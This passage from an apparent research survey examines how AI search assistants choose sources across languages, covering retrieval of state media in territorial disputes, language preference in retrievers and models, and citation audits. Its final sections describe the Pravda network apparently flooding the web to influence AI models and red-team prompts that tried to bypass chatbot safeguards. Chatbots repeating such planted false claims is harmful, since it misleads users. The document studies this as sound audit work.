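The researchers ran all four combinations on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, which makes 16 settings.

### One side's articles, and everyone's

Retrieving state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of the 16 settings, left it about the same in 6 and raised it in 2. When the same models retrieved Wikipedia articles instead, agreement rose in 7 of 8 settings and fell in none.

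The gaps between languages were widest when a model had only one side's articles and those articles were in English. For Command-R and Llama, the gap was over 100%. Domestic articles from one side had a weaker effect, which may be surprising because governments would seem to have more reason to stir up their own citizens than to persuade foreigners. Li and colleagues suggest that articles for foreigners may be more one-sided about disputes, or that models may adopt a position more readily when it is in English. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations.

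In English, a Russian state-controlled outlet states that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one states that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". The two countries' domestic articles contradict each other just as directly, so the example doesn't favour either explanation.

Pooling all the claimants' outlets made the answers more consistent and narrowed the gap, for every model and both kinds of article. It also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, particularly with domestic articles. This is possible because a model can give the same answer in every language and still differ from Wikipedia's list. A pool can also be unbalanced. In the English articles that the researchers examined, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the facts on most topics to do with Crimea. Ukrainian outlets had published 4,066 articles in English, compared with 215,984 from Russian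 outlets. A model that draws on such a pool could settle on one side's answer because that side published more.

Ordinary searches are rarely as one-sided as query-level retrieval. Even in Uyghur, more than 80% of pages come from outside state media. The closest real case is the soft censorship that Citizen Lab found in China, where a query containing a politician's name returns only approved sites. If an assistant runs such a search, its user gets results very like those in the top left cell of the table. The English version gave the most dramatic numbers, but it is harder to match to anything an assistant does, since a search in English would normally also return other countries' outlets.

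An earlier experiment gives cleaner evidence that the retrieved documents change the answers. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) used the same disputes but retrieved paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one condition, they gave the model paragraphs in a different language from the question. A Spanish question about Ceuta, for example, might come with paragraphs from Arabic Wikipedia. The language gap turned negative, meaning that models named the controlling country less often when asked in its own language than when asked in its rivals' languages. The questions were still in the same languages, so the swapped documents must have caused the reversal.

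Retrieval from Wikipedia otherwise made the models less partisan. Command-R's gap fell from 28.7% with no documents to 12.2% with paragraphs in the question's language and 5.9% with paragraphs in all the relevant languages. Paragraphs in the question's language also narrowed GPT-4o's gap, but slightly lowered its overall consistency score, from 79.9 to 77.2.

Reading in only one language did not widen the gap when the model searched Wikipedia, whose editors in every language work under a neutrality policy, but the gap widened greatly when the same model searched one government's English-language press. The comparison isn't exact, because the Wikipedia search covered only articles about the territory and its claimants, while the later search covered everything the outlets had published. Still, it suggests that the harm comes mainly from slanted sources and much less from searching in a single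 language.

### Wikipedia as the yardstick

The researchers measure factual accuracy by "agreement with Wikipedia", which is a weak measure. It relies on a list from English Wikipedia as of May 2023. The list names no single controlling country for 90 of the 251 territories, so those count only towards consistency. For the rest, it records who controls each territory, not who has the better claim. Israel annexed the Golan Heights in 1981, but most of the world considers them Syrian. If the list names Israel as the controller, a model that answers "Syria" loses marks even though most governments would agree with it. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that disputed territories have no ground truth.

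The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the answer key came from Wikipedia and models can be expected to agree with it more after reading Wikipedia. The drop in 8 of 16 settings is good evidence that state media changed the models' answers, but weaker evidence that the answers became less true.

The consistency score avoids this problem because it compares a model's answers only with one another. The language gap still uses the list, but mostly as a fixed reference for measuring whether the model's answer changes with the language, whichever country Wikipedia names.

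Another limitation is that all four models date from 2024. Li and colleagues chose them to compare the results with those of the Wikipedia experiment, and they leave newer models for later work.

It is hard to guess whether newer models would follow retrieved documents more or less closely. In the Wikipedia experiment, documents changed Llama's answers the least and Command-R's the most, and only Command-R had been trained specifically to answer from retrieved text. Today's assistants have had a great deal of such training, which may make them follow a one-sided source more closely. But they also reason at length before they answer. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) had GPT-4o weigh conflicting documents against each other before answering questions from the territorial-dispute set. This raised GPT-4o's two consistency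 scores by 15% and 19.6% compared with ordinary retrieval. Such reasoning might help a model that draws on media from all the claimants, but it would help much less if the model received only one side's articles, because it would have little to weigh.

### Which languages the retriever favours

In these experiments, the researchers chose which countries and languages the documents could come from. In an ordinary search, no one makes this choice, and two parts of the system can skew the result. The retriever may rank pages in some languages higher, and the model may make more use of pages in some languages. Researchers call both tendencies "language preference". Counting citations in finished answers doesn't separate the two, so it was hard to explain why Suzgun and colleagues found that answers to Hindi questions often cited English Wikipedia.

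In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) tested the two parts separately. They invented a festival on a made-up planet and a war between two made-up regions, so that no model could already know about them. They prepared 170 documents in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, with two versions of each story. Some facts appeared in both versions, some in only one, and some contradicted each other.

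The eight retrievers in the study filled 68% of their top ten places with documents in the question's language. With five languages, a retriever that ignored language would have filled about 20%. Neutral questions and questions that sought support for one side gave the same result. Most of the documents in the other languages would therefore never have reached the model.

Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, found a stronger preference for English. They measured preference by translating foreign-language pages into the question's language, ranking everything again, and counting how many places the translated pages rose. Suppose two pages move from third and fifth place to first and fourth. They have climbed three places in total, out of the six they would have climbed if each had reached the top, so the score is 50 on a scale of 100. The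 content of the pages is the same after translation, so a high score means that they had been ranking low because of their language.

The researchers then repeated the test with translations into other languages. For English questions, the score was 56 when they translated pages into English and 33 to 37 for seven other languages. For questions in other languages, translating pages into English scored at least as high as translating them into the question's own language. The two were level for Chinese and Japanese questions, while English was slightly ahead for Korean and well ahead for Portuguese (47 against 39). *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) repeated the test and, before applying its own correction to the scores, again found English close to the maximum.

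The two sets of results may differ because the studies used different documents and questions. Sharma and colleagues wrote documents that were equally available in every language. Park and Lee used questions translated from an English collection, whose answers come mainly from English Wikipedia, which gave English pages an advantage.

The choice of retriever also affects which languages the retrieved documents are in. In the Wikipedia experiment of 2024, Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's retriever was 1.29 times as likely to return a paragraph in the question's language as one in another language, while the ratio for M3, an open-source retriever, was 1.64. OpenAI's retriever returned 1.7 times as many English paragraphs as M3. Language preferences can also change between versions of a retriever, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next. Sharma and colleagues found that,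 after the question's own language, an older OpenAI retriever favoured Arabic for questions in German, Chinese and Hindi, while its successor favoured English.

In many systems, a second program called a reranker reorders the retriever's results. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, found that rerankers also favour English and the question's language, and that their selections fall well short of the best available.

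*MLAIRE* (2026), a proposed method for testing retrievers, treats a preference for pages in the question's language as partly legitimate. Users prefer results they can read, and models answer less accurately when the question and the page are in different languages. But its test applies when equivalent pages exist in several languages, and pages from opposing countries are seldom equivalent. For the user in Ankara, a retriever that favours Turkish pages returns the local reporting on the Akdere fire that the user wants. However, two-thirds of the Turkish coverage that the assistant can reach takes the ministry's side, so the retriever passes on that slant by favouring Turkish, even though it has no political leaning.

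For the user in London, the same preference would tend to push the Turkish reports of the inspector's warning below the English pages.

### Which languages the model favours

In the second half of *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma and colleagues skipped the retriever and gave each model two documents in different languages. When one document was in the question's language, 42% of answers drew on that document, 30% drew on the other, and 9% combined them. The remaining answers matched neither document.

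The preference for the question's language depended heavily on the type of question. For broad questions, such as a request for a summary, models used the document in the question's language 57% of the time and the foreign-language one 25% of the time. When the question asked for a fact that only one document contained, the rates were nearly equal, at 41% and 40%. A user who already knows about an inspector's warning can ask about it and has a fair chance of getting an answer from a foreign report, but one who asks only what happened at the mine is less likely to learn of the warning.

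If neither document was in the question's language, the models leaned slightly towards languages with more text online. They favoured English documents most, at 49%, and Arabic ones least, at 40%. *Not All Languages are Equal* (2024) also found a lean towards English when it gave models parallel documents in eight languages, so that no language had an advantage in content.

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, isolated the effect most carefully. They took English questions from a Reddit forum and several relevant English documents for each. A strong model wrote answers with citations, and the researchers kept 792 sentences whose citations they had verified. They then showed each sentence and the documents to another model and checked whether it would cite the right one. Finally, they translated only that document, left everything else in English, and repeated the test.

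All six models cited the right document less often when it wasn't in English. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest, cited it 86% of the time when it was in English, 75% when it was in Russian and 67% when it was in Arabic or Swahili. Aya 23, a much smaller model trained on many languages, fell from 60% with English to 22% with Swahili. The drop was largest when the document was in the middle of the list. Some of the drop may come from the machine translation, which was only reasonably good. But Ki and colleagues also found that models often cited irrelevant English documents, which poor translation wouldn't explain. When the question was in another language, the models preferred documents in that language.

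This set-up is close to the London user's situation, with one foreign report among several English pages. Even if the search retrieves the Turkish report, a model may ignore it, or use it but cite something else. The study tested six open models from 2024 and 2025, and it didn't include Turkish.

The pattern varies by language. In the 2024 Wikipedia experiment, Li and colleagues compared the share of retrieved paragraphs in the question's language with those paragraphs' share of GPT-4o's citations. For Korean questions, 55% of the paragraphs were in Korean but only 29% of the citations were. For questions in traditional Chinese, the shares were 34% of the paragraphs and 45% of the citations. English questions hardly tested the model's choice of sources, because 94% of the paragraphs the retriever selected were in English, even though it had several languages to choose from.

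Park and Lee found that models also answered Korean and Chinese questions much better when all the documents were in the question's language, and that translating everything into English did not help. Llama 3.1 8B scored 50 on Korean questions with Korean documents and 26 with English ones. The scoring method probably exaggerates the difference, because it counts short strings of characters that match the correct answer, so a model that copied a name in Latin letters would have lost marks for a right answer.

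A model can also give different answers from the same page depending on the language of the question. Li and colleagues give an example about the Spratly Islands, which several countries around the South China Sea claim. They limited GPT-4o to English Wikipedia, and the retriever returned the same neutral paragraph for every language. The model chose Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese, explaining that Vietnam's claims were "well-established and recognized in its legal framework". When asked in simplified Chinese, it chose China and mentioned that China administers the islands as part of Hainan province.

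## Which sources assistants use in different languages and countries

Commercial assistants choose their own pages from the live web, and auditors can't control which ones. To find out whose reporting reaches the user, auditors can ask several assistants the same question, change its language or the user's apparent location, and count the outlets that appear in the results.

### Measuring diversity and domestic news

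Kerche and colleagues ran the audit that best separates language from location. They took events from GDELT, a database that groups worldwide news coverage by event. For each of nine countries (Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti), they selected the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned events from late April to late May 2025. They dropped events that had little to do with the country, leaving 1,901.

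GPT-4o mini wrote a question about each event, such as how Colombia's government had responded to UN concerns about indigenous groups, and translated it into Spanish, Portuguese or French. To represent locals, tourists, diaspora users and foreigners, the researchers asked each question in English and in the local language, with the location set to the event's country or to the United States. They sent the questions to four assistants (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar) and three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo), keeping the first ten results of each search. They made 49,207 requests in all and analysed only the news sites among the results.

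Their first measure is the effective number of outlets. A plain count of different outlets can mislead, because a system might cite 500 outlets once each and take everything else from Reuters. The researchers instead ask how often two answers share a source. Pick two different answers at random, then pick one outlet at random from each. The chance that both picks are the same outlet is C:

C = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / (|Sᵢ| × |Sⱼ|)

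Here n is the number of answers with at least one news outlet, Sᵢ is the set of outlets in answer i, and the vertical bars mean the number of outlets in a set. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers. The effective number of outlets is N = 1 / C.

Suppose four answers each cite one source: A, A, A and B. Of the twelve ordered pairs of answers, six join two answers that cite A, and each of these adds 1 to the sum. The other six include B and add nothing. C is therefore 6/12, or 0.5, and N is 2. N is slightly high in very small samples. With thousands of answers in the same three-to-one proportion, it would be 1.6. An N of 100 means that the answers overlap as much as if they drew evenly on 100 outlets.

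The second measure is the domestic share, the average proportion of an answer's outlets that come from the country where the event happened:

D = (1 / n) × Σ |Sᵢ(domestic)| / |Sᵢ|

Every answer counts equally, however many sources it cites. If one answer cites a single domestic outlet and another cites ten outlets, two of them domestic, their domestic shares are 100% and 20%. D is then 60%, even though only three of the eleven sources are domestic.

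Neither measure accounts for who controls an outlet. A Venezuelan state broadcaster and an independent Venezuelan website both count as domestic, so a higher share of domestic sources is not always better.

### Assistants compared with search engines

On average, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned to local users were domestic. The domestic share was lower for all four assistants, by 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points.

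| System | Effective outlets, local user | Effective outlets, foreigner | Domestic share compared with search engines, local user | Domestic share compared with search engines, foreigner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 | −3.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 | −9.2 points | −0.4 points |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 | −9.5 points | −2.3 points |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 | −11.6 points | +1.8 points |
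| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 | | |
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 | | |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 | | |

The outlet figures compare answers about the same country. For local users, Claude and Grok used more outlets than Google but fewer than Bing or Yahoo, while GPT-4o mini and Perplexity used fewer than all three. In English, every assistant used a narrower range of outlets than every search engine, mainly because the search engines returned far more variety than they did for local users, while most of the assistants changed little.

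GPT-4o mini had the narrowest range of sources. With all nine countries pooled, its answers to foreigners overlapped as much as if they drew evenly on about 14 outlets. Perplexity was the only assistant whose sources in English stayed diverse in the pooled comparison.

Perplexity also seemed not to use the user's location. The researchers gave it different countries for local and diaspora users, who asked the same questions in the same language, but its effective number of outlets was similar, at 18.4 for local users and 17.4 for diaspora users. Developers can't assume that filling in a location field changes the results.

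The domestic share also depended on the country and the search engine. Only Brazil and Argentina averaged above 50% in every system, and the share generally rose with the number of websites registered under a country's own domain, such as ".br". In Peru, Google's domestic share differed from those of the other two by more than 20 percentage points, so an assistant could show Peruvians much less of their own press because of the search provider it uses.

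A low domestic share isn't always a fault. One question asked who, according to his family, had campaigned for an American veteran whom Venezuela had just released. Grok's first six sources were five American outlets and an Indian one, and American reporters were well placed to speak to the family. Some questions also had little to do with the country they were filed under. One filed under Mexico was about a Kentucky Derby event in the Quad Cities, on the border of Iowa and Illinois. Such questions lower the share for every system, though, so they probably don't explain why the assistants did worse than the search engines.

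The models are a bigger limitation. All four date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. GPT-4o mini is also hard to compare with the others because the researchers could see only the pages it cited, not everything it retrieved. Its range of sources may look narrow partly for that reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku was available in only five of the nine countries.

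*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) compares each outlet's citations with its visits. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the outlets' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 when one outlet has all the citations or visits, and dividing 10,000 by the index gives an effective number of outlets similar to the one above. In the median country, citations were more concentrated than visits for all five assistants measured with the main dataset, from 1.23 times as concentrated for Grok to 2.08 times for Gemini. Some of this concentration is unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few sources.

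The assistants also favoured different outlets from the ones people visit. The most-cited outlet was the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries. The assistants' rankings of outlets tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the ranking by visits, so switching assistants may add less variety than a user would expect.

### When English sources replace local ones

Suzgun and colleagues ran their BBC News test in February 2026 with newer models. They generated 25 questions a day for two weeks from each of six services (US and Canada, Afrique, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). They asked Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini each question in the language of its service, and told the models to cite their sources. Local journalists write for these services in their own languages, so every question had at least one good source in its language.

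The models still relied heavily on English-language sources. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site overall and among the top three for five of the six services. Nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English, and the exception was Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state news agency.

For Hindi questions, English Wikipedia received 3.1% of citations. The most-cited Indian outlets were Hindustan Times (2.5%), Aaj Tak (2.2%) and India Today (2.1%), and of these only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received 5.4%, while RBC, the most-cited Russian-language outlet, received 2.2%. These percentages are small because the models spread their citations over many sites.

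English sources sometimes led to wrong answers. BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English-language shipping sites gave 10–12%, perhaps for a different date or a different group of workers, and a model that read them chose the higher figure. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% for the other services. But the models also relied on English pages for Russian, Arabic and Turkish questions, and did almost as well on those as on English ones. Relying on English therefore seems to reduce accuracy most when a story is local and English outlets cover it in less detail. BBC Hindi carries many such stories, which explains part of the gap.

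Suzgun and colleagues sent all their questions from servers in the United States, so every non-English question was in effect asked by a speaker of that language living there. Someone asking in Hindi from Delhi might get more Hindi sources. The researchers couldn't tell whether the search engines and models favoured English or the events had more coverage in English. The laboratory evidence on language preference makes it plausible that they favoured English.

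Earlier products had the same tendency. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) describes an audit in which Microsoft's Copilot relied mostly on British and American sources in every language tested.

The switch is even clearer when the user writes in English about a country where people speak another language. For its *AI Information Map*, which covers Hungary among other countries, the Media and Journalism Research Center asked ten assistants, in both Hungarian and English, the same 20 questions about Hungarian news and public life. It collected about 320,000 answers by rephrasing the questions thousands of times, but the published percentages come from a hand-coded sample of 400 runs. The center also runs State Media Monitor, whose ratings both Carragher and Carley and the territorial-dispute researchers used.

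Hungarian-language newsrooms received 20.3% of citations when the question was in Hungarian and 3.7% when it was in English. The share going to English-language titles about Hungary, such as Daily News Hungary and the Budapest Times, was 2.2% for Hungarian questions and 7.5% for English ones. EU institutions and Reuters were the two most-cited sources for English questions. A diplomat or investor who asks in English will therefore get information about Hungary mostly from foreign sources and a few small English-language titles, and rarely from the newsrooms that break the country's stories.

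### When the user's language brings in a controlled press

In a country where the government controls much of the press, this reliance on English can help. In the Akdere example, it would keep out most of the state-controlled reports, but also most of the reports that mention the inspector's warning.

An assistant that uses sources in the user's language can end up relying on a controlled press. Switching to English sources can avoid this, but it replaces local reporting with foreign reporting.

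An assistant's answers depend heavily on which outlets it finds in the user's language. For Arabic questions, GPT-4o mini cited Al Jazeera most, and many of its other citations of outlets in the region's languages were of RT's Arabic site and two Egyptian newspapers. For Russian questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited Zerkalo, an independent Belarusian outlet that publishes in Russian from exile, about three times a day.

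In both cases the assistant found pages in the user's language from another country's press. The Arabic speaker got the Russian government's account, while the Russian speaker got reporting by journalists whom the Belarusian government had driven abroad. Outlets in several countries often publish in the same language, and exiled journalists can make up for some of what a government suppresses at home. The comparison is only illustrative, though, because the languages, questions and models all differ.

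How much of the Arabic result counts as state-controlled depends on the definition. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of the quality of AI news answers, puts Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, in the same category as RT, but excludes the BBC and Germany's Deutsche Welle from that category. Classing Al Jazeera with the BBC would make GPT-4o mini's figure much lower.

Carragher and Carley measured the effect of language across countries using Search Arena, a collection of questions that real users asked search-grounded assistants. About 40% of the questions were not in English. When users asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations of that country's news outlets were to state-controlled outlets, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

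| Country and language | Citations of the country's outlets | To state-controlled outlets | State-controlled share of citations | State-controlled share of visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia, Russian | 1,037 | 233 | 22% | 29% |
| China, Chinese | 689 | 158 | 23% | 17% |
| Vietnam, Vietnamese | 625 | 16 | 3% | 1% |
| Turkey, Turkish | 74 | 2 | 3% | 1% |
| Hungary, Hungarian | 55 | 0 | 0% | 4% |
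| Iran, Persian | 28 | 1 | 4% | 1% |

Nearly all of the evidence comes from Russia and China. The counts for Turkey, Hungary and Iran are too small to support conclusions. Vietnam doesn't allow private ownership of news outlets, so its figure is implausibly low, and the labels must be missing most of its state press. The labels may be too broad elsewhere. By the same count, 11 of 55 citations of Czech outlets went to state-controlled media, about the same share as in Russia, although Reporters Without Borders gives the Czech Republic 84 out of 100 for press freedom and Russia 25.

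Carragher and Carley also report that assistants cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of visits. The ratio is high because the assistants cited large commercial outlets only 0.61 times as often as expected from their share of visits, not because they favoured state-controlled outlets, which they cited almost exactly in proportion to visits. In Russia, state-controlled outlets had a smaller share of citations than of visits, so people who asked an assistant in Russian saw somewhat less of them than the country's news audience does.

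Search Arena users also chose their own questions. People who write in Chinese about China probably ask about different things from people who write in English, and some topics lead to official sources in any language. The difference between 16.7% and 6.0% may partly reflect this. Carragher and Carley caution that statistical claims based on this dataset are hard to defend. Their much larger dataset, from mostly English questions, showed no general preference for state-controlled outlets, even among outlets that publish in other languages. The preference appeared only when the question was in the country's language.

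Language also seems to matter less where the local press is mostly free. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, tested chatbots in five widely spoken European languages and found that the language of a question made little difference to how often they cited Russian state sources on the war in Ukraine.

### Which outlets a search can reach

The Media and Journalism Research Center chose Hungary partly to test whether assistants would amplify a press under government influence. Viktor Orbán's party governed for 16 years until it lost the April 2026 election, and a foundation aligned with the party had gathered about 500 media titles. If searching in the local language always favoured a controlled press, the Hungarian answers should have relied on those titles.

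In Hungarian, the assistants cited Telex (3.4% of citations) and 24.hu (2.9%) more than any other Hungarian newsrooms. Telex was founded by journalists who had resigned from Index.hu after its editor was dismissed in 2020. The assistants cited two pro-government titles less often. Origo, which all ten assistants described as a source to treat with care, received 1.2% of citations, and Magyar Nemzet received less than 1% overall.

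One likely reason is that many of the pro-government outlets were broadcasters. Many Hungarians get their news from television, but assistants search for text, and the public channels and the private broadcaster TV2 barely appeared in the citations. The independent newsrooms published a lot online. A government's dominance of television therefore doesn't necessarily extend to the sources an assistant finds.

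Assistants can end up relying on state media when independent outlets restrict AI companies' access. FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that many leading newspapers in democracies have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state outlets from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China are free to read. It found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of the answers it collected. That figure counts Al Jazeera, one of the most-cited sources, as propaganda, so a narrower definition would probably reduce it.

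Blocking can have a large effect on which sources assistants cite. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its work without permission. Suzgun and colleagues tested assistants with questions drawn entirely from BBC stories. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. Suzgun and colleagues think the gap may have more to do with which companies respect the restrictions than with the quality of their search.

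NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that AI answers and ordinary search results linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at mostly similar rates. This is consistent with assistants inheriting these sources from search and adding few of their own.

The choice of assistant can affect which sources are cited as much as the language does. In the Hungarian audit, nearly a third of ChatGPT's citations went to EU institutions and Reuters. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited Telex most. Only DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, had the Russian state news agency TASS among its leading sources, at 1.6%.

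An assistant may also cite an outlet that it would warn people about. When the researchers asked which Hungarian sources to trust, seven of the ten assistants advised caution about Index.hu, usually because its owner had changed. Yet Index.hu was among the ten most-cited sources in the study, and 47 of its 50 citations came in answers to Hungarian questions. Hungarians who ask about the news are the most likely to get an answer based on Index.hu, but they will see the warning only if they ask separately about sources.

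### Baidu's reliance on its own sites

In China, a search company can also be the publisher of the sources it shows. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent Baidu and Google 500 everyday questions that people had typed into Bing, both in English and in Chinese translation. They ran the searches in June and July 2026 and recorded the sites that each company's AI overview displayed as sources. Baidu produced an overview for 82% of the Chinese questions but only 4% of the English ones, so they left Baidu's English results out of the comparison.

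Baidu's Chinese overviews repeated the same sites more often than Google's Chinese overviews did. They displayed an average of 15 different sites, close to Google's 18.6, but across all the questions Baidu used 443 sites and Google used 2,843. Baidu's most common site accounted for 27.1% of its references, compared with 6.6% for Google's. Baidu's leading sources were mostly its own services, including its encyclopedia, Baike, and its question-and-answer site, Zhidao.

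The researchers counted each of these services as a separate site. Grouping them by owner would make Baidu's sources look more concentrated still.

Google's Chinese and English overviews shared only 179 of the 5,341 sites that appeared in either, or 3.4%. Many of those sites appeared only once or twice, which would keep the overlap low in any case. Baidu in Chinese and Google in English shared only 0.8% of their sites.

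The answers themselves were much more alike. Li, Guan and colleagues compared them using embeddings, with a score of 1 meaning that the program detected no difference in meaning. Median similarity was 0.81 between the two companies' Chinese answers and 0.70 between Baidu's Chinese answers and Google's English ones. The program processed only the opening of longer answers, and a high score doesn't mean that an answer is correct.

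This similarity is reassuring only for the kinds of questions the researchers asked, which were mostly about general knowledge, health and prices. Two encyclopedias with different owners will usually agree on what causes an inflamed pancreas. But if asked about Xi Jinping, Baidu would answer from pages on its own sites, found with its own search engine, and Chinese censorship rules apply to both. The researchers also ran every search from Milan, so people in China may see different sources.

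## How often answers cite state media or repeat false claims

Auditors who read finished answers measure which sources an answer links to separately from which claims it supports, because an answer can cite a state-controlled outlet to contradict it, or repeat a false claim without citing anyone. Their published rates vary from 5% to about 70%, mostly because they asked different kinds of questions and counted different things as failures.

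Much of this work concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers and publish it in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Very few people read the sites, and one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month. This led researchers to suspect that the network publishes for AI models rather than people.

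### Two audits of the Pravda network

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites' reliability, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. Its analysts put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a "malign" prompt designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles.

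A third of the prompts were attempts to make the chatbots produce misinformation, and the headline figure doesn't separate them from ordinary questions. The scoring was also strict, because an answer counted as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a warning to be cautious. NewsGuard wrote that the network's 3.6 million articles were now part of what Western AI systems produce, but this went beyond its data, since the audit found links to 92 different articles. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* passed NewsGuard's claim on to a wider audience.

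NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the subject. Four days after publishing the audit, it launched a service that supplies AI companies with lists of false claims and the sites that spread them, and it quoted the 33% figure in the announcement (NewsGuard, 2025). That is a good reason to want independent checks, though it doesn't make the figure wrong. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, complain that NewsGuard made such checks difficult by not releasing its full set of prompts.

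An earlier NewsGuard report, *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), found a similar rate. Chatbots repeated claims from a different Russian operation, a set of fake American local news sites, 32% of the time. The similarity may reflect how NewsGuard chooses and words its tests more than the success of either operation.

On April 22, 2025, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 thirteen yes-or-no questions in English, from Manchester and from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three were about broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The last five closely matched stories found only on Pravda sites, such as one claiming that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers asked each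 chatbot every question four times in each city, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

Supporting false claims and linking to Pravda were mostly failures of different chatbots. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but an audit that counted only links would have missed them because Gemini never linked to Pravda. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda links but seldom supported the claims.

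The sample is also effectively smaller than 416. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to the study (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), shows that all 34 links came from five questions. For three of them, Copilot linked to Pravda all eight times it was asked. Without Copilot, the rate would have been 6 in 312, or 2%.

When the researchers repeated a question, the two answers differed on whether they supported the claim in 3–4% of cases for three of the chatbots and 17% for Gemini. A 2024 audit involving two of the same researchers found inconsistencies in up to 53% of a chatbot's answers about the war in Ukraine. Better models may explain the improvement, although the questions also differed.

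The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for a ban that never happened. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and told the chatbots to begin with "yes" or "no". A chatbot has to reject the premise of NewsGuard's question to answer correctly, while the yes-or-no question prompts it to check whether the ban happened.

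### Neutral, biased and malicious questions

ISD's audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), directly measured how a question's wording affects the answer. It used a neutral, a biased and a malicious question on each of five topics about the war in Ukraine. The malicious questions were milder than NewsGuard's. In one, the user claims to be a journalist and asks for examples of Ukraine grabbing men off the street to conscript them. ISD put the 15 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages and collected 300 answers.

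Russian "state-attributed" sources appeared in 18% of the answers overall. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. The category covers official government channels, state-controlled media and outlets that conceal their links to the state. ChatGPT cited such sources nearly three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones. Grok's rate hardly changed, and Gemini refused to answer some of the biased and malicious questions.

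These are citation rates, and a citation isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who asks for evidence of a Russian accusation should expect some Russian sources, so the 24% partly reflects chatbots giving users what they asked for. The 11% is a better guide to what an ordinary user sees.

FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports a higher rate, with 20% of neutral questions about the war leading to citations of the Pravda network or TASS. But FDD asked only about 20 neutral questions on each conflict and ended every prompt with "Cite your sources", which probably produced longer lists of links. The paper also reports that Claude cited Pravda for the latest casualty figures when Google's first 100 results contained no Pravda page. Claude appears to search with Brave, not Google, so this is weak evidence that it sought out a Pravda page.

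### Chatbots compared with search results

Comparing assistants with search engines helps show how far an assistant is to blame for a false answer. NPR and NewsGuard made this comparison in July 2026, using 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each claim, then entered the 30 questions in English into six chatbots with web access and into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

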